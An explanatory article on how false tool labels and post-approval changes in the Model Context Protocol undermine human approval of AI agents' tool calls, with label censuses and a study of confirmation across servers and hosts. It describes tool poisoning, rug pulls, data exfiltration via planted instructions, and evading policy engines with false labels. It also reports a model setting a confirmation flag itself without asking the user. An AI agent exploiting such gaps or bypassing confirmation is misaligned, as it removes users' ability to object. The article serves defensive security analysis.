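# False tool labels and changes after approval: how they undermine human oversight of AI agents

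## What a person approves when an AI agent uses a tool

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, querying a database or sending an email. The model only produces text. An application around it, the host, finds the tool requests in that text and executes them. Hosts include ChatGPT, Claude and code editors with a built-in agent, such as Cursor and Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Many hosts ask the user for permission before certain actions, and much of the human control over agents depends on this step. But the tools often come from outside suppliers, and a host usually has little information about them beyond the supplier's description. That description may be false from the start, or it may be true when the person approves the tool and become false later. How far these two failures undermine approval depends on what the person approves,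 and when.

Most hosts obtain outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, introduced in November 2024. The protocol's maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building on it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server. MCP servers are usually programs that people install on their own computers, as Simon Willison explained in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025). Others run on the supplier's machines, and the host reaches them over the internet. A client, in the strict sense used in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), is the component inside the host that holds the connection to one server.

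The server publishes a tool definition for each tool. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires a name and an input format and provides for a plain-language description. A definition can also contain a display title, icons, an output format and labels, which are yes/no fields about the tool's effects, such as whether it only reads data.

### From listing to execution

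For example, an invented note-keeping server has three tools: `search_notes`, `save_note` and `delete_note`. When the host connects, it requests the list of tools, and the server returns their definitions. The host places these in the model's input alongside the person's messages. The person then asks, "What did I write about the boiler?" The model matches the question against the tool descriptions, picks `search_notes` and produces a call with the input "boiler". The host either asks the person to approve the call or proceeds without asking. If the call goes ahead, the host sends it to the server, which runs its code and returns text that the model uses to write an answer.

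*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, describes much the same sequence and calls its approval step flawed because the person is asked to decide based on descriptions that a supplier can fake. The next step has a further weakness, because nothing in the sequence ties the code that runs to the definition that arrived at the start. The host receives a description of `search_notes` and later sends a request to whatever has that name.

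Hosts do not fetch the tool list again before every call. Since July 2026, each list has had to come with a lifetime, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes describes as a freshness hint, and the host can keep using its copy until that lifetime runs out. The specification's example sets it at five minutes. A server can also announce that its list has changed. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the host must first open a stream and ask for such notices, and the server must not send kinds of notice that the host did not request. The notice does not include what changed, so the host must fetch the list again to find out. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python programmers, a server that stores notes adds a search tool while running and notifies the hosts that are listening, which see the new tool when they next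 request the list.

Change notices work well for suppliers who want their changes known. But the specification only recommends sending them, even for servers that declare support for them, so a supplier with something to hide can leave them out. The host then discovers the new definition at its next fetch, and only if it compares that definition with the old one. According to a thread on Cursor's forum, the editor did not act on change notices in the middle of a session. A notice to the host may also never reach the user, because the protocol does not prescribe a particular way of involving the user. Notices cover only what the server publishes, so a supplier who rewrites the code behind `search_notes` without changing its definition has no changed list to announce.

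### Installation, session, single call

The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. Willison suggested treating that "should" as a "must", but hosts can still choose when to ask for approval, and they do so at quite different moments.

The earliest approval happens at installation. VS Code shows a dialog when the person first starts a server or changes its configuration, with a link to that configuration, which contains either the server's web address or the command that launches it. The editor discovers the server's tools only after the person has agreed. Someone who installs the note-keeping server this way has therefore approved a supplier and a launch command before seeing any of its tools. VS Code omits the dialog when the person starts the server directly from the configuration file, and its security guide warns that servers configured in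 a project's own files can start without a separate prompt once the person has marked the whole project as trusted. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a process for company workspaces in which an administrator can review the tools themselves before approval. After approval, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs until an administrator publishes an update.

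Approval for a session comes later, usually when the model first tries to use a tool. The person sees the tool's name and the inputs of that first call, and approves later calls without seeing their inputs. Sessions vary in length. In VS Code, closing the window does not withdraw the approval, which can still apply when the person resumes the session. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes a remembered choice that lasts for one conversation and ends if the person reloads the page.

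Some approvals have no end date. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains how to trust every tool of a server with one checkbox. Anthropic has a switch that turns off approval requests before each call for all the tools of a connector, which is its name for a link to an outside service. GitLab, a software development platform, offers a setting that approves "all current and future tools" from a server. Under that setting, the note-keeping supplier could add an `export_notes` tool next month, and the agent could run it without asking, even though the tool did not exist when the person gave consent.

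A person sees the most when approving a single call. VS Code displays the tool's name and inputs, and ChatGPT's developer mode lets the person expand the full content sent and returned. VS Code's security guide advises people to read these inputs and not just the agent's explanation of them. This helps when the model has made a mistake or been tricked, but much less when the tool's label is false. A `search_notes` tool can receive the input "boiler" whether or not its label is true, and the dialog doesn't show what the code will do with that input.

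Whether the approval dialog appears at all may also depend on the tool's definition. ChatGPT's developer mode asks for approval by default before write actions, and it counts a tool as a write action unless its definition has the read-only label. The supplier sets that label and so influences whether the person is asked.

### Two ways for approval to miss the tool

To distinguish the two failures, let D₀ be the tool's definition when the person approves it and D₁ its definition when the host calls it. Let B₀ and B₁ be the actual effects of the tool's code at those two times, and let S(D) be the effects that a definition D states. In a misdeclaration, the stated effects differ from the actual ones at approval (S(D₀) ≠ B₀). In a post-approval change, the definition, the behaviour or both change between approval and the call (D₁ ≠ D₀ or B₁ ≠ B₀).

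| Failure | Condition | In the note-keeping server |
|---|---|---|
| Misdeclaration | S(D₀) ≠ B₀ | `search_notes` has a read-only label, but its code also deletes any duplicate notes it finds |
| Definition change | D₁ ≠ D₀ | `save_note` gains an input field for the person's email address |
| Behaviour change | B₁ ≠ B₀ | `search_notes` starts sending a copy of every matching note to an outside address, under the same definition |

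Not every inequality is harmful. Some arise because suppliers correct spelling or add features, and a definition that warns of deletions the tool never makes is merely overcautious. An inequality is dangerous for approval when B includes an effect that the person could not have learned about from D.

When a tool's behaviour changes but its definition does not, the definition no longer matches the code, just as with a misdeclaration. A careful tester who tries out `search_notes` on the day of approval might catch the misdeclaration by noticing the missing duplicates, but no test that day can reveal code the supplier has not yet written. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary wallpaper tool that begins to search the user's documents for financial files weeks after approval, while its name and version number stay the same.

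Security engineers call the underlying weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A program checks something and then acts on it without confirming that it is still the same. In the textbook case, a privileged program checks whether a user may write to a certain file and then opens the file by name. If the user swaps the file between the two steps, the program writes to a file it never checked. 8kSec, a security-training firm, applies the idea to MCP, where approval is the check and the tool call is the use. The gap may last seconds when the person approves a single call, or months when the approval is permanent.

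The two general remedies for changes after approval are to repeat the check at the moment of use or to keep the exact thing that passed it. A host can do either with a tool's definition, for example by pinning it, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved text and comparing later versions against it. It is harder to do either with the tool's behaviour. A local server is a program on the person's own machine, so the person can keep it at one version, but a remote server's code sits with the supplier, and the host has no copy to compare. Asking the person before every call does not solve this, because the code still runs after they have said yes. Re-checking the definition does not help with a misdeclaration, where the text was wrong from the start.

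### Poisoned descriptions, rug pulls and the suppliers behind them

Both failures are easy to confuse with tool poisoning. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), from the agent security company Invariant Labs, introduced that term for malicious instructions in a tool's description that the model reads and the person normally does not see. These instructions steer the model towards actions that nobody requested, possibly using another supplier's legitimate tools. A misdeclaration, by contrast, undermines the approval step and needs no instruction to the model. For example, a read-only label on a tool that deletes notes would mislead a host even if the model ignored the label. Poisoning can also occur with a definition change, which can add malicious instructions to a tool that a person has already approved. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" differently, to mean impersonation, in which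 a malicious tool copies the name and description of a trusted one.

*From Viral to Void* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency fraud, traces the term "rug pull" to the English idiom of pulling the rug out from under someone. In cryptocurrency, it means that a project team attracts investors' money and then suddenly withdraws it. One variant relies on malicious logic inside a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, including the mechanism that lets the team upgrade the contract's code. This variant is similar to changing how an AI agent's tool behaves while keeping its definition the same.

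Invariant Labs carried the term "rug pull" over to MCP on 1 April 2025, using it for a server that changes a tool's description after a person has approved the tool. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote the Invariant Labs notice, added in an online discussion of the article *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security* that Claude and Cursor did not then notify people of such changes. Willison's post brought the term to a wider audience a few days later. Bhatt and colleagues extended it to cover changes to code as well as text. In this broader and more useful sense, a rug pull is a deliberate change to the definition or behaviour of a tool that a person has already approved.

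The word "deliberate" covers only the malicious supplier, who plans the deception. A compromised server belongs to an honest supplier who has lost control of it, perhaps because an attacker broke in or because someone tampered with a software library it relies on. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) lists tampered libraries separately from rug pulls for this reason, and so do Shen and colleagues. A careless supplier intends no harm but copies a definition from another tool and forgets to correct the label, or adds a feature without updating the description. A background check may expose a malicious supplier, but it does little about a compromised server and nothing about a careless mistake.

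The result for the person can be the same in all these cases, so a measure of the damage should not depend on anyone's motives. Let A be the set of effects that the host may allow without asking the person, either because its rule exempts them, as it might exempt reading, or because the person has already agreed to them. The host should ask for approval whenever B₁ contains an effect outside A. But the host cannot observe B₁, so it compares A with the effects stated in the tool's definition, or only checks whether the tool's name is on an approved list. An approval rule is subverted when a call that should have required approval runs without the host asking, or when the person is asked to approve it based on a false description.

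The `search_notes` tool also deletes duplicate notes. If the host runs tools labelled read-only without asking, the tool deletes them without the person's knowledge. If the host asks before every call, the person sees a request to search for "boiler" and approves it, not knowing that the call will also delete notes.

When a person clicks "yes" out of habit on an accurate dialog, the oversight is poor, but the approval rule has worked as intended. VS Code's "Allow all" mode runs every call without confirmation, so there is no approval rule to subvert. A supplier who rewrites a tool's entire description without notice also subverts nothing, as long as the tool's effects stay within what the person agreed to and any dialog still describes them correctly.

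## The read-only and destructive labels in the Model Context Protocol

A supplier can put four optional labels, which the protocol calls annotations, in a tool definition. One is the read-only label that helps decide whether ChatGPT's developer mode asks for approval. The specification's March 2025 revision introduced the labels, and the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, has the same four.

| Label | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do with it |
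|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | If true, skip the approval dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates (false means that it only adds things) | true | If true, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect on the environment | false | If true, retry after a failure |
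| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | true | If true, treat what comes back as possibly untrustworthy |

The definitions come from the schema in the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK. The last column follows *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog.

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything and does no harm when repeated. A supplier can set each of the four labels to true or false or leave it out, which gives 81 combinations. The defaults and this rule reduce these to ten distinct meanings, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest.

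By default, a tool without labels is treated as the worst case, one that modifies things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and deals with the outside world. But the host has to fill in these values itself. In the Python SDK, an omitted label reaches the host as an empty value, which Python treats as false in a simple test, so a careless programmer can easily read a missing `destructiveHint` as "no".

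In the invented note-keeping server, `delete_note` is easy to label. It is destructive, and it is also idempotent because deleting the same note twice leaves the same result as deleting it once. An idempotent tool can therefore still do harm. The documentation for Nuxt, a web application framework, has the same pair of labels on a tool that deletes user accounts.

### A logged search, an undoable deletion, a paid query

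Suppose that `search_notes` writes every search term to a log. The definition of `readOnlyHint` depends on the word "environment" but doesn't specify whether that includes the server's own records. A supplier who takes the environment to be the person's notes will label the search read-only. A stricter supplier will count the log and label the tool a non-destructive write, because a log entry only adds something. ChatGPT's developer mode would then ask for confirmation before every search. Both suppliers are following the definition honestly. Neither label indicates that somebody now has a record of everything the person looked up, which the person might mind.

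If `delete_note` moves the note to a bin from which the person can restore it, the update is not clearly destructive or additive, the two kinds that the schema contrasts. "Destructive" is the safer label, since the definition reserves false for tools that only add. *Enforcing MCP tool annotation policies with Cedar*, by the software company Stacklok, explains the label as covering "irreversible or destructive operations", but the schema's definition does not mention irreversibility.

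A tool can also be non-destructive under the schema but irreversible. Sending an email deletes nothing, so a supplier can correctly label an email tool non-destructive, although nobody can recall the message. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, argue that the effects of tools do not fit on one scale from reversible to irreversible. Calls that add one to a counter give the same total in any order, but repeating a call changes the total. A deletion is safe to repeat, but the result can depend on whether it comes before or after another edit.

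A read-only tool can still cost the user money. Some data services charge for each search. Because the search changes no data, the read-only label fits, and a host may run it without asking. The host may also repeat the search after a timeout, so the user pays twice. The supplier could count the user's balance as part of the environment and label the search as a write, but the user would then see a request to approve a change and might not realize that the change was a charge.

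A label also has to cover every call a tool can receive. *SEP-1862*, a Specification Enhancement Proposal (a suggested change to MCP) from Sam Morrow of GitHub, gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete. The supplier must label it destructive, so people get a warning even when the agent only needs to read a file. Calls to a read-only tool can also vary greatly in risk. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on small language models as agents, assigns risk to each call based on the tool and its inputs, so a narrow lookup and a bulk export can fall into different risk tiers even when they use the same tool.

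These examples make it harder to say what counts as misdeclaration. A read-only label is clearly false on a search that deletes duplicate notes, but on a search that keeps a log, it is false only under one reading of the definition.

### The argument over untrusted labels

While the labels were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of MCP, thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer wanted hosts to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title, which was then grouped with the four labels and doesn't affect what a tool does. According to the Model Context Protocol post, the compromise was to call everything a hint and have hosts distrust hints by default. Each host could then choose how far to rely on a particular server's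 hints, depending on how well it knew that server.

The current revision has two versions of this rule. On the tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification, hosts "MUST" consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. In standards, a capitalised "MUST" marks a binding requirement, but this one covers only how hosts regard a label. A note in the schema covers what hosts do and is closer to Hosmer's position, but it uses an ordinary "should". Under that note, hosts should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers, and skipping an approval dialog is surely such a decision.

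Neither passage explains what makes a server trusted. According to the March 2026 post, most hosts treat every installed server as trusted. If so, the rule excludes very few labels, because a host only receives them from servers that somebody has connected to it.

The case for ignoring untrusted labels can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The supplier writes the label, and the host cannot check it against the code.
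2. A label that the host cannot check carries no information.
3. A host should not act on a label that carries no information.
4. So a host should ignore labels from suppliers it has no other reason to trust.

Hosts cannot check a tool's labels against its code. Someone could read the source of a server that runs on their own machine, but the approval process does not include that step, and they cannot read a remote server's code.

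An unchecked label may still carry some information. Most suppliers don't want to deceive anyone, and a tool that an honest supplier calls read-only is more likely to be read-only than one with no label. Whether that is enough to justify skipping the approval dialog depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that a tool labeled read-only has an effect that needs approval, H the harm from such a call, r the chance that the person would stop the call if asked, and c the burden of a dialog in time and attention. On average, skipping the dialog is worthwhile when p × r × H < c.

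The factor r makes labels look a little better, because a person who sees only a search for "boiler" will probably approve the hidden deletion too, so the host loses little by not asking. The factor p makes them look worse. A host that deals with strangers can't estimate p from the labels it has seen so far, because once hosts skip dialogs for read-only tools, attackers have a reason to write "read-only". The label is then least reliable where H is highest. Hosmer's position is therefore reasonable for a server that may be malicious and too strict for one whose supplier is merely unknown, but a host usually can't tell which kind it has.

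A host can use a label to ask for approval more often as well as less often, so it is a mistake to treat all ways of acting on a label alike, as in the remaining premise.

### Declared danger and declared safety

A host can safely rely on a label that says a tool is destructive, whoever supplied it, because if the label is false, the only result is an unnecessary request for approval. It needs a reason to trust a read-only label, because if that label is false, the host lets the tool destroy something without asking the user. The same holds for the other two labels. A host that relies on a false idempotent label for a payment tool may retry a call and pay an invoice twice, and one that relies on a false closed-world label may be less careful about instructions hidden in the text the tool returns.

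Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applies this reasoning to tools labeled both read-only and destructive. Under the schema, `destructiveHint` has no meaning for a read-only tool, so a host that follows the schema strictly will ignore it there. Codex used to do this, so a tool with both labels set to true could run without approval. The code change *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* gave the destructive label precedence, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the same rule.

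However, the asymmetry is of limited use, because the defaults already assume the worst. Declaring a tool dangerous therefore changes nothing in a host that applies them strictly, and every value that differs from the default is a reassurance. If such a host also refuses reassurances from unknown suppliers, it will ask for approval before every call to their tools, whatever the labels are, as Hosmer proposed. Declared danger adds something only in hosts that apply the defaults less strictly when labels are missing, or that use it to show a stronger warning than usual. The function that the Codex change edited, for example, does not treat an omitted `destructiveHint` as true.

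Believing a tool's label when it declares danger also has drawbacks. In the proposal, Morrow warns of confirmation fatigue, in which people see so many dialogs that they stop reading them, and adds that models may avoid tools labelled destructive. Believing the label is safe only in the sense that the tool has no effect until the user has been asked.

One of the two main replies from defenders of labels is to grade trust by supplier. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login knows who wrote the labels, so it can let a read-only label switch off the dialog and treat the same label on a server from the open internet as information only. This answers Spahr-Summers's question for the company, but the March 2026 post calls it a design opportunity, not yet a widely available feature. Trusting a supplier mostly means trusting its intentions, but labels can also be wrong through carelessness.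 The company's own programmers can be as careless as anyone. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), which compared tools' descriptions with their behavior, notes that mismatches can come from ordinary drift in documentation.

The other reply is to let a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call, weigh labels against other evidence. Stacklok's product ToolHive, for instance, checks each call against such rules before the request goes to the server. The rules can cover the whole session as well as a single tool. Willison has described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow instructions planted in an email or a web page and send private data to an attacker. The danger of an email search therefore depends on the agent's other tools,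 and an engine could block tools that send data out once the session has accessed private data.

Such an engine is only as reliable as its independent evidence. If it relies on `openWorldHint` alone to identify tools that interact with outside systems, a malicious supplier can get past it by setting the label to false. A firewall that blocks the connection works regardless of the label. The March 2026 post also recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to limited resources, for anything that needs a guarantee.

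### How suppliers use the labels

All of this assumes that suppliers write labels. Trofimov and Novikov copied the entire official MCP registry, a public list of servers, on 27 July 2026. They asked each of the 9,234 servers with a remote address for its list of tools, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for 98,291 in total. They recorded the labels without calling any of the tools, so they measured what suppliers declare but not whether it is true.

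A single publisher, listed as io.github.pipeworx-io, accounted for 44,227 tools, or 45.0% of the total, and every one of them had all four labels. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one label and 30.3% had all four. Including that publisher raises these figures to 74.0% and 61.7%.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 candidates in the registry that people install on their own computers, and tried each one once, without repairs or passwords. Only 195 ran. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no labels. Of the servers that ran, 72 labelled every tool, 122 labelled none, and one had no tools. This suggests that developers decide whether to use labels once for a server, or for the software that generates its definitions, and seldom tool by tool.

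Afsar also ran the same test on 24 well-known servers he had picked by hand. Only 16 of them ran, and the share without labels was 41.5%. He concluded that hand-picked samples make the situation look better than it is. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found the opposite in 100 server projects selected by popularity on GitHub, where only 325 of 1,856 tools had annotations. They left out projects that generate tool definitions while running, which may have removed many automatic labels. Because Afsar's comparison uses only 16 hand-picked servers, it is weak evidence for a general rule about popular servers.

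| Study | Sample | Tools without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | Remote servers in the registry | 26.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | The same, without the largest publisher | 47.2% |
| Afsar | Random draw of local servers | 58.8% |
| Afsar | Hand-picked local servers | 41.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Popular projects on GitHub | 82.5% |

In every row but the first, which one publisher dominates, between two-fifths and four-fifths of tools have no labels. Under the defaults, a host should treat all of these as potentially destructive, even though many surely only read data. Host makers therefore have a strong reason to relax the defaults. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that a label protects a person only if it leads the host to prompt them for confirmation.

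Labels are often set without anyone considering the particular tool, so they may carry little information. StackOne, a company that sells connections to business software, derives labels from a short list of effects for each action, and it always sets `openWorldHint` to true because all its actions call outside services. That is accurate, but a host can't use it to tell one StackOne tool from another. Another program, described in *Add tool annotations* (mattt, 2025), sets default labels according to the HTTP verb, the word such as GET or DELETE that marks the type of a web request. By convention GET only retrieves data, so a web service that breaks the convention will get a false read-only label even though nobody lied.

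The census shows signs of such templates. The most common combination was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, which appeared on 39.9% of all tools. Without the largest publisher, its share fell to 7.3%. Suppliers vary their labels somewhat, and 76.7% of the servers with labels and more than one tool used at least two combinations. But on the typical server with labels, one combination covered about four-fifths of the tools.

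Suppliers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on tools they had also labelled read-only, where the protocol gives it no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation, so about three in four of the applicable labels marked a tool as only adding things. The two percentages hardly change without the largest publisher. A host can safely trust a label that declares a tool destructive, but such labels are rare, so a host that requests approval only when it finds one will seldom do so.

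Suppliers had few good examples to copy. MCP's maintainers publish a sample server called Everything, and until May 2026 only one of its 18 tools had annotations. *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) labelled the others and was meant to make the server a complete reference for developers. Suppliers also had little incentive to label tools carefully, since according to the MCP blog post, no host as of March 2026 let people filter tools by label or showed the labels in its approval dialogs.

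### New labels, as hints or as contracts

The March 2026 post counted five open proposals for new labels or closely related features, including `secretHint`, `unsafeOutputHint` and `trustedHint`. The most developed is SEP-1913, which people at GitHub and OpenAI wrote after running into gaps in their own use of MCP. It would let suppliers declare how sensitive a tool's data is, where its inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome of a call might be. kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* describes these declarations for a trial version. The proposal covers health records, financial data and passwords, the categories a policy engine would need in order to recognise the private-data part of Willison's trifecta.

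In April 2026 an interest group formed to consider the proposals together, with Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as facilitators. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four draft proposals for discussion and limits the group to recommendations. Members also want to settle whether labels should apply to a tool's results as well as to the tool, and whether labels should be able to change from one call to the next.

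The demand for more labels comes mainly from large organisations, which the March post describes as wanting a much richer set. The post also describes developers of autonomous agents who regard approval dialogs as friction and rely on sandboxing. It suggests several questions for judging a proposal. One is how a host would behave differently if it had the new labels, which the maintainer Jonathan Hefner asked about an early draft. Another is whether the proposal is a hint, which informs a decision and remains useful if some suppliers get it wrong, or a contract, which has to be true. The post proposes moving contracts out of the labels and into the systems that grant permissions or run the code.

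Despite its name, `readOnlyHint` can be a hint in one host and a contract in another. If a host uses it to skip a confirmation dialog, the user's protection depends entirely on the label being true, whereas a mistake hardly matters if the host only uses it to sort a menu. Hosts can more safely rely on a label that warns of danger than on one that claims safety. The same is true of SEP-1913's sensitivity labels. A host can accept a supplier's label that a result contains medical data and tighten its rules for the rest of the session, but it cannot treat a missing label as proof that the result contains nothing sensitive.

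Morrow's own proposal, *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), would have the host send the server the intended inputs before a call, and the server would return the tool's definition with labels for that particular call. The `manage_files` tool could then be labelled read-only when the agent reads a file and destructive when it deletes one. This would deal with the over-prompting, and it would make an honest supplier's labels much more accurate. But its main benefit is to remove dialogs, which is safe only if the labels are true, and they would still come from the same supplier. A malicious supplier would see the inputs before deciding how to label the call.

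The extra step also gives the supplier another chance to change the tool definition the host has on record. Connor Peet of Microsoft, who liked the proposal, asked what a host should do if the returned definition has a different input format from the one it had been using. The draft allowed the other fields to match the original definition but did not require them to.

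## Whether a person is asked: a study of 1,000 server repositories and 41 hosts

Hosts that always or never ask for approval treat true and false labels alike. The harm a false label can do therefore depends on how many hosts ask at all, and on how many of those check the label first. Junwei Yao and four co-authors measured this in *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026) by reading the source code of servers and hosts. They assumed that both are honest and that the danger comes from the model, which may misread a task or follow an instruction planted in text it has read. For each destructive tool, they checked whether a call has to wait for a person's decision by default.

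### Questions from the host and from the server

The host can ask the person before it forwards a call, using the kind of dialog described so far. The server can also ask, through an MCP message called elicitation. When the model calls `delete_note` on the invented note-keeping server, the server can hold the call and send the host a question such as "Delete this note permanently?" The host shows the person the question and returns the answer, and the server then deletes the note or keeps it.

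This works only if the host has declared that it supports elicitation. If it hasn't, the server must decide alone whether to refuse (fail-closed) or proceed (fail-open), and the specification gives no guidance on which to do. Yao and colleagues describe a database server in the official registry with a tool that drops an entire database. The tool asks for confirmation by elicitation, but if the host can't relay the question, it drops the database without asking. Cline, LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel neither relay such questions by default nor ask any of their own before a call, so with any of these four hosts, the tool would drop the database before anyone could object.

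Some server authors fail open on purpose. When elicitation is unavailable, a server for Kubernetes, a system that manages large groups of computers, proceeds by default with actions that its rules say need confirmation. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". That assumption is reasonable for some hosts but wrong for many others, and the protocol gives the server no way to check whether the host has already asked the user.

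### Sampling the servers

The official registry contained 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 were public, active, original projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. Yao and colleagues took the 200 with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and drew 800 at random from the rest. They analyzed the code as text, without running it. Their rule-based program, the extractor, found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on verbs in the name such as "delete" or "send", labels, descriptions and signs of a confirmation step. They set aside 100 tools that they had used to develop the extractor and drew 366 of the others for close reading.

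The researchers counted a tool as destructive if a call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is broader than that of `destructiveHint`, which allows a supplier to correctly label an email tool non-destructive. They then sorted the destructive tools into five tiers by the confirmation that the server itself requires by default.

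| Tier | What the server requires | Example | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and there is no destructive label | A tool that deletes a file as soon as the model calls it | 70% |
| T1 | Nothing, but there is a destructive label | A tool that deletes a contact, labelled destructive | 20% |
| T2 | A confirmation that the model can supply itself | A tool that refuses until the model repeats the call with `confirm=true` | 8.9% |
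| T3 | A person's answer if the host can relay the question, otherwise nothing (fail-open) | The tool that drops a database | 0.2% |
| T4 | A person's answer in every case (fail-closed) | A tool that returns an error and does nothing if the host lacks elicitation | 0.5% |

A T4 server can reach the person through elicitation or through a separate channel, such as an approval page on the web. The separate channel works with any host.

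Two language models from different companies, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, assigned the tiers without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases and on its tier in 95%. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, re-read the code to settle the disagreements, after which 269 of the 366 tools counted as destructive.

Two human annotators then checked 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They reached the same tier for 58. They were sure whether a tool was destructive in 56 cases and agreed with the models in 51 of those. In the other five, the models had classified an action as destructive that the annotators thought reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this would remove an estimated 12% or so of the destructive tools. The study also tested the models on 20 real tools whose confirmation code or labels had been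 edited to fit a known tier, for instance by moving a fail-open fallback into a helper function where it was harder to spot. Both models classified all 20 correctly, along with four unedited tools and 30 servers written for the test. The tiers therefore look reliable, but the models' judgement of what counts as destructive is somewhat too broad.

The estimates in the table are weighted, because the sample deliberately contains too many popular repositories. The share in tier *t* is

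p̂ₜ = Σ w_c (N_c / n_c) d_c,t ÷ Σ w_c (N_c / n_c) d_c

where the sums run over cells *c*, each a combination of the tier that the extractor had provisionally assigned and the group the repository came from (top 200 or random). N_c is the number of flagged tools in the cell, n_c the number that the models coded, d_c the number of those that were destructive, and d_c,t the number that were destructive and in tier *t*. The weight w_c is 1 for the top 200, which stand only for themselves, and about 21.7 for the random group, where 800 repositories stand for 17,354. In the random group, for example, the models coded 71 of the 404 tools that the extractor had put in T0, so each of them counts for about 123 tools in the registry. A T0 tool from the top 200 counts for about seven.

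### Nine in ten destructive tools leave confirmation to someone else

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%) are in T0 or T1 and have no confirmation on the server's side. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain. The interval for T0 alone is 43% to 88%, so the study provides little evidence about how many destructive tools have an accurate label.

The 90% also depends on a large correction. To test the extractor, Yao and colleagues had the models list every tool in 40 of the repositories. This turned up 319 destructive tools, and the extractor had flagged only 54 of them. The missed tools were all in T0, T1 or T2, and most were in T0. Many were hard to detect because the project generated them from a table or registered them through another framework. About 28% of the flagged tools were in T2, and the correction lowers that share to 8.9%. Forty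 repositories are a small sample for such a large correction, but leaving out any one repository with missed tools keeps the overall figure between 87% and 91%.

A confirmation flag in T2 does not protect against a mistaken or manipulated model, because the model can set the flag itself. In tests on a small purpose-built server, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user. The user had asked for the deletion, so no harm followed, but the flag had not given anyone a chance to object.

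Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation. A reading of all 36 found 168 tools, in 19 of the repositories, that ask the person by default before a destructive action. When the host can't relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse, 30 proceed, and 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set. So 130 of the 168, or 77%, can then run without the person's answer. The estimated shares for T3 and T4 in the table are somewhat too low, because they include only flagged tools and the extractor flagged few of the tools that elicit. A correction could hardly make them large, though, because so few repositories use elicitation.

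### Three in four hosts never ask

The 41 hosts are popular open-source projects. Twenty-five are applications that people use directly, and 16 are agent SDKs, software kits that developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced through each host's code how a fresh installation handles an ordinary tool call. A second agent, from another company, independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each. The authors also ran seven hosts against their test server, and the outcomes matched the code, except that one release lacked an elicitation feature present in the source.

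Yao and colleagues count VS Code among seven hosts that ask before ordinary calls. But VS Code doesn't ask before calling tools labeled read-only, so when considering the effect of false labels, it should be grouped with Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex.

| How the host decides by default | Hosts | What a false read-only label achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 16 applications, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat, n8n and OpenHands, and all 16 SDKs | Nothing, because the call would have run anyway |
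| Asks whatever the label | Continue, Crush, Gemini CLI, Jan, Kimi Code CLI, Zed | The dialog still appears, but the person may approve an effect it doesn't show |
| Consults labels | Codex CLI, VS Code | The dialog disappears |
| Lets a language model judge | Qwen Code | Uncertain, because it depends on how the model judges the call |

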